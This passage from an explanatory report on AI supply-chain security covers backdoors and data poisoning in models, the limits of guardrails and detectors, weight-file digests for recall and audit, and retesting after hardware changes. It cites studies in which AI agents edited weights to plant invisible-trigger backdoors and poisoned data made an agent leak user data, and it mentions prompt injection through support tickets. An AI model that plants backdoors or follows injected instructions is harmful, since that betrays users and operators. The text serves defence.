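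Practical tools have a mixed record. *Malice in Agentland* (2026) reports that a small number of poisoned examples made an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time. Four guardrail models, which screen another model's inputs or outputs, failed to prevent this, as did a defence that works on the weights. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presented a two-stage method for detecting backdoors inserted with LoRA, a common technique for making adapters. A detector built for one way of inserting a backdoor may miss others. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that no mainstream test collection includes detailed examples of backdoors in a model's structure, so progress is difficult to measure.

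Backdoors are becoming easier to plant, and an attacker may now need only access to a capable AI agent rather than expertise in machine learning. *TrojanMaxxing* (Bagchi, 2026) reports that agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 inserted backdoors into models that process images and text. The agents read the models' weights and edited them directly, without any training, and designed an invisible mark to serve as the trigger. The attacks succeeded 93% to 100% of the time in content moderation and 78% to 100% in reading text from images, and the models stayed accurate on ordinary images.

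Hu and colleagues suggest watching what a model does instead of searching for the trigger. Whatever activates the backdoor, an agent has to issue a command before it can damage a computer, and other software can block that command or ask a person to approve it. This protects the support company if its assistant can run commands, but it doesn't help much if the assistant's only harmful act is to give a customer a false answer.

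### Why the checks are still useful

Integrity checks make it easier to find the source of a problem. Suppose the assistant starts to give dangerous advice. If the digests on the server don't match the approved release, somebody has changed the files since approval. If they do match, the engineers can stop looking for an intruder in the storage system and test the stored copies from each earlier stage: Meta's original, the fine-tuned version and the four-bit conversion. They can then investigate the stage that produced the first copy to misbehave. This method can mislead them if the cause is a quantization attack, because the original behaves well even though its publisher planted the harm.

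The checks also make a recall possible. Once a harmful model has been identified, a company can search all its servers for the digest, whatever the file is called. Fine-tuned and quantized copies have different digests, so finding them requires a record of which model each one came from. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* traced fine-tuned copies of flagged models through Hugging Face tags that name the base model. It also found 185 software packages linked to code that mentions a flagged model. Publishers can omit the base-model tags or get them wrong, so the signed training records described earlier would be a better basis for a recall.

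Finally, a digest connects a safety test to the exact model tested. A report that gives a score for "Llama 3.1 70B" could refer to any of several releases and hundreds of conversions. If the report includes the digests, the company can confirm that it has the same files. But Weight2Shell and FloatDoor show that matching files aren't enough, so the report should also name the software and chip used in the test.

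| Change | Digest of the main weight files | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or quantization | Changes | The new files |
| New adapter or chat template | Stays the same | The model together with the new file |
| New compiler, driver or serving program | Stays the same | The model on the new software |
| Different kind of chip | Stays the same | The model on the new chip |

Antipov reports that CertiK likewise recommends testing a model where it will run and repeating the tests after a change of hardware, driver or serving software. Running a full set of safety tests after every driver update would be expensive, but an operator could instead send the same few hundred prompts through the old and new systems and compare the answers. This would have a good chance of exposing the FloatDoor model, which wrote insecure code in response to ordinary requests, but would probably miss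 a backdoor that also needed a rare phrase in the prompt.

In tests by Loose and colleagues, two defences other than a trusted supply chain worked against their attack, at least when the attacker hadn't prepared for them. Their conclusion that trusted supply chains are "the only viable safeguard" until defences against the attack become standard is therefore too strong. Still, a company that can't inspect 70 billion weights has to choose whom to trust, and signatures help it check that a model comes from a source it chose.

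None of these controls applies when someone misuses an unmodified model through ordinary prompts. A customer might persuade the assistant to reveal another customer's order, or hide instructions in a support ticket that the assistant later reads. The weights, template and software would still match the approved release, and a trusted execution environment would correctly attest to them. The company has to deal with this risk by other means, such as giving the assistant access only to the records of the customer it is talking to.
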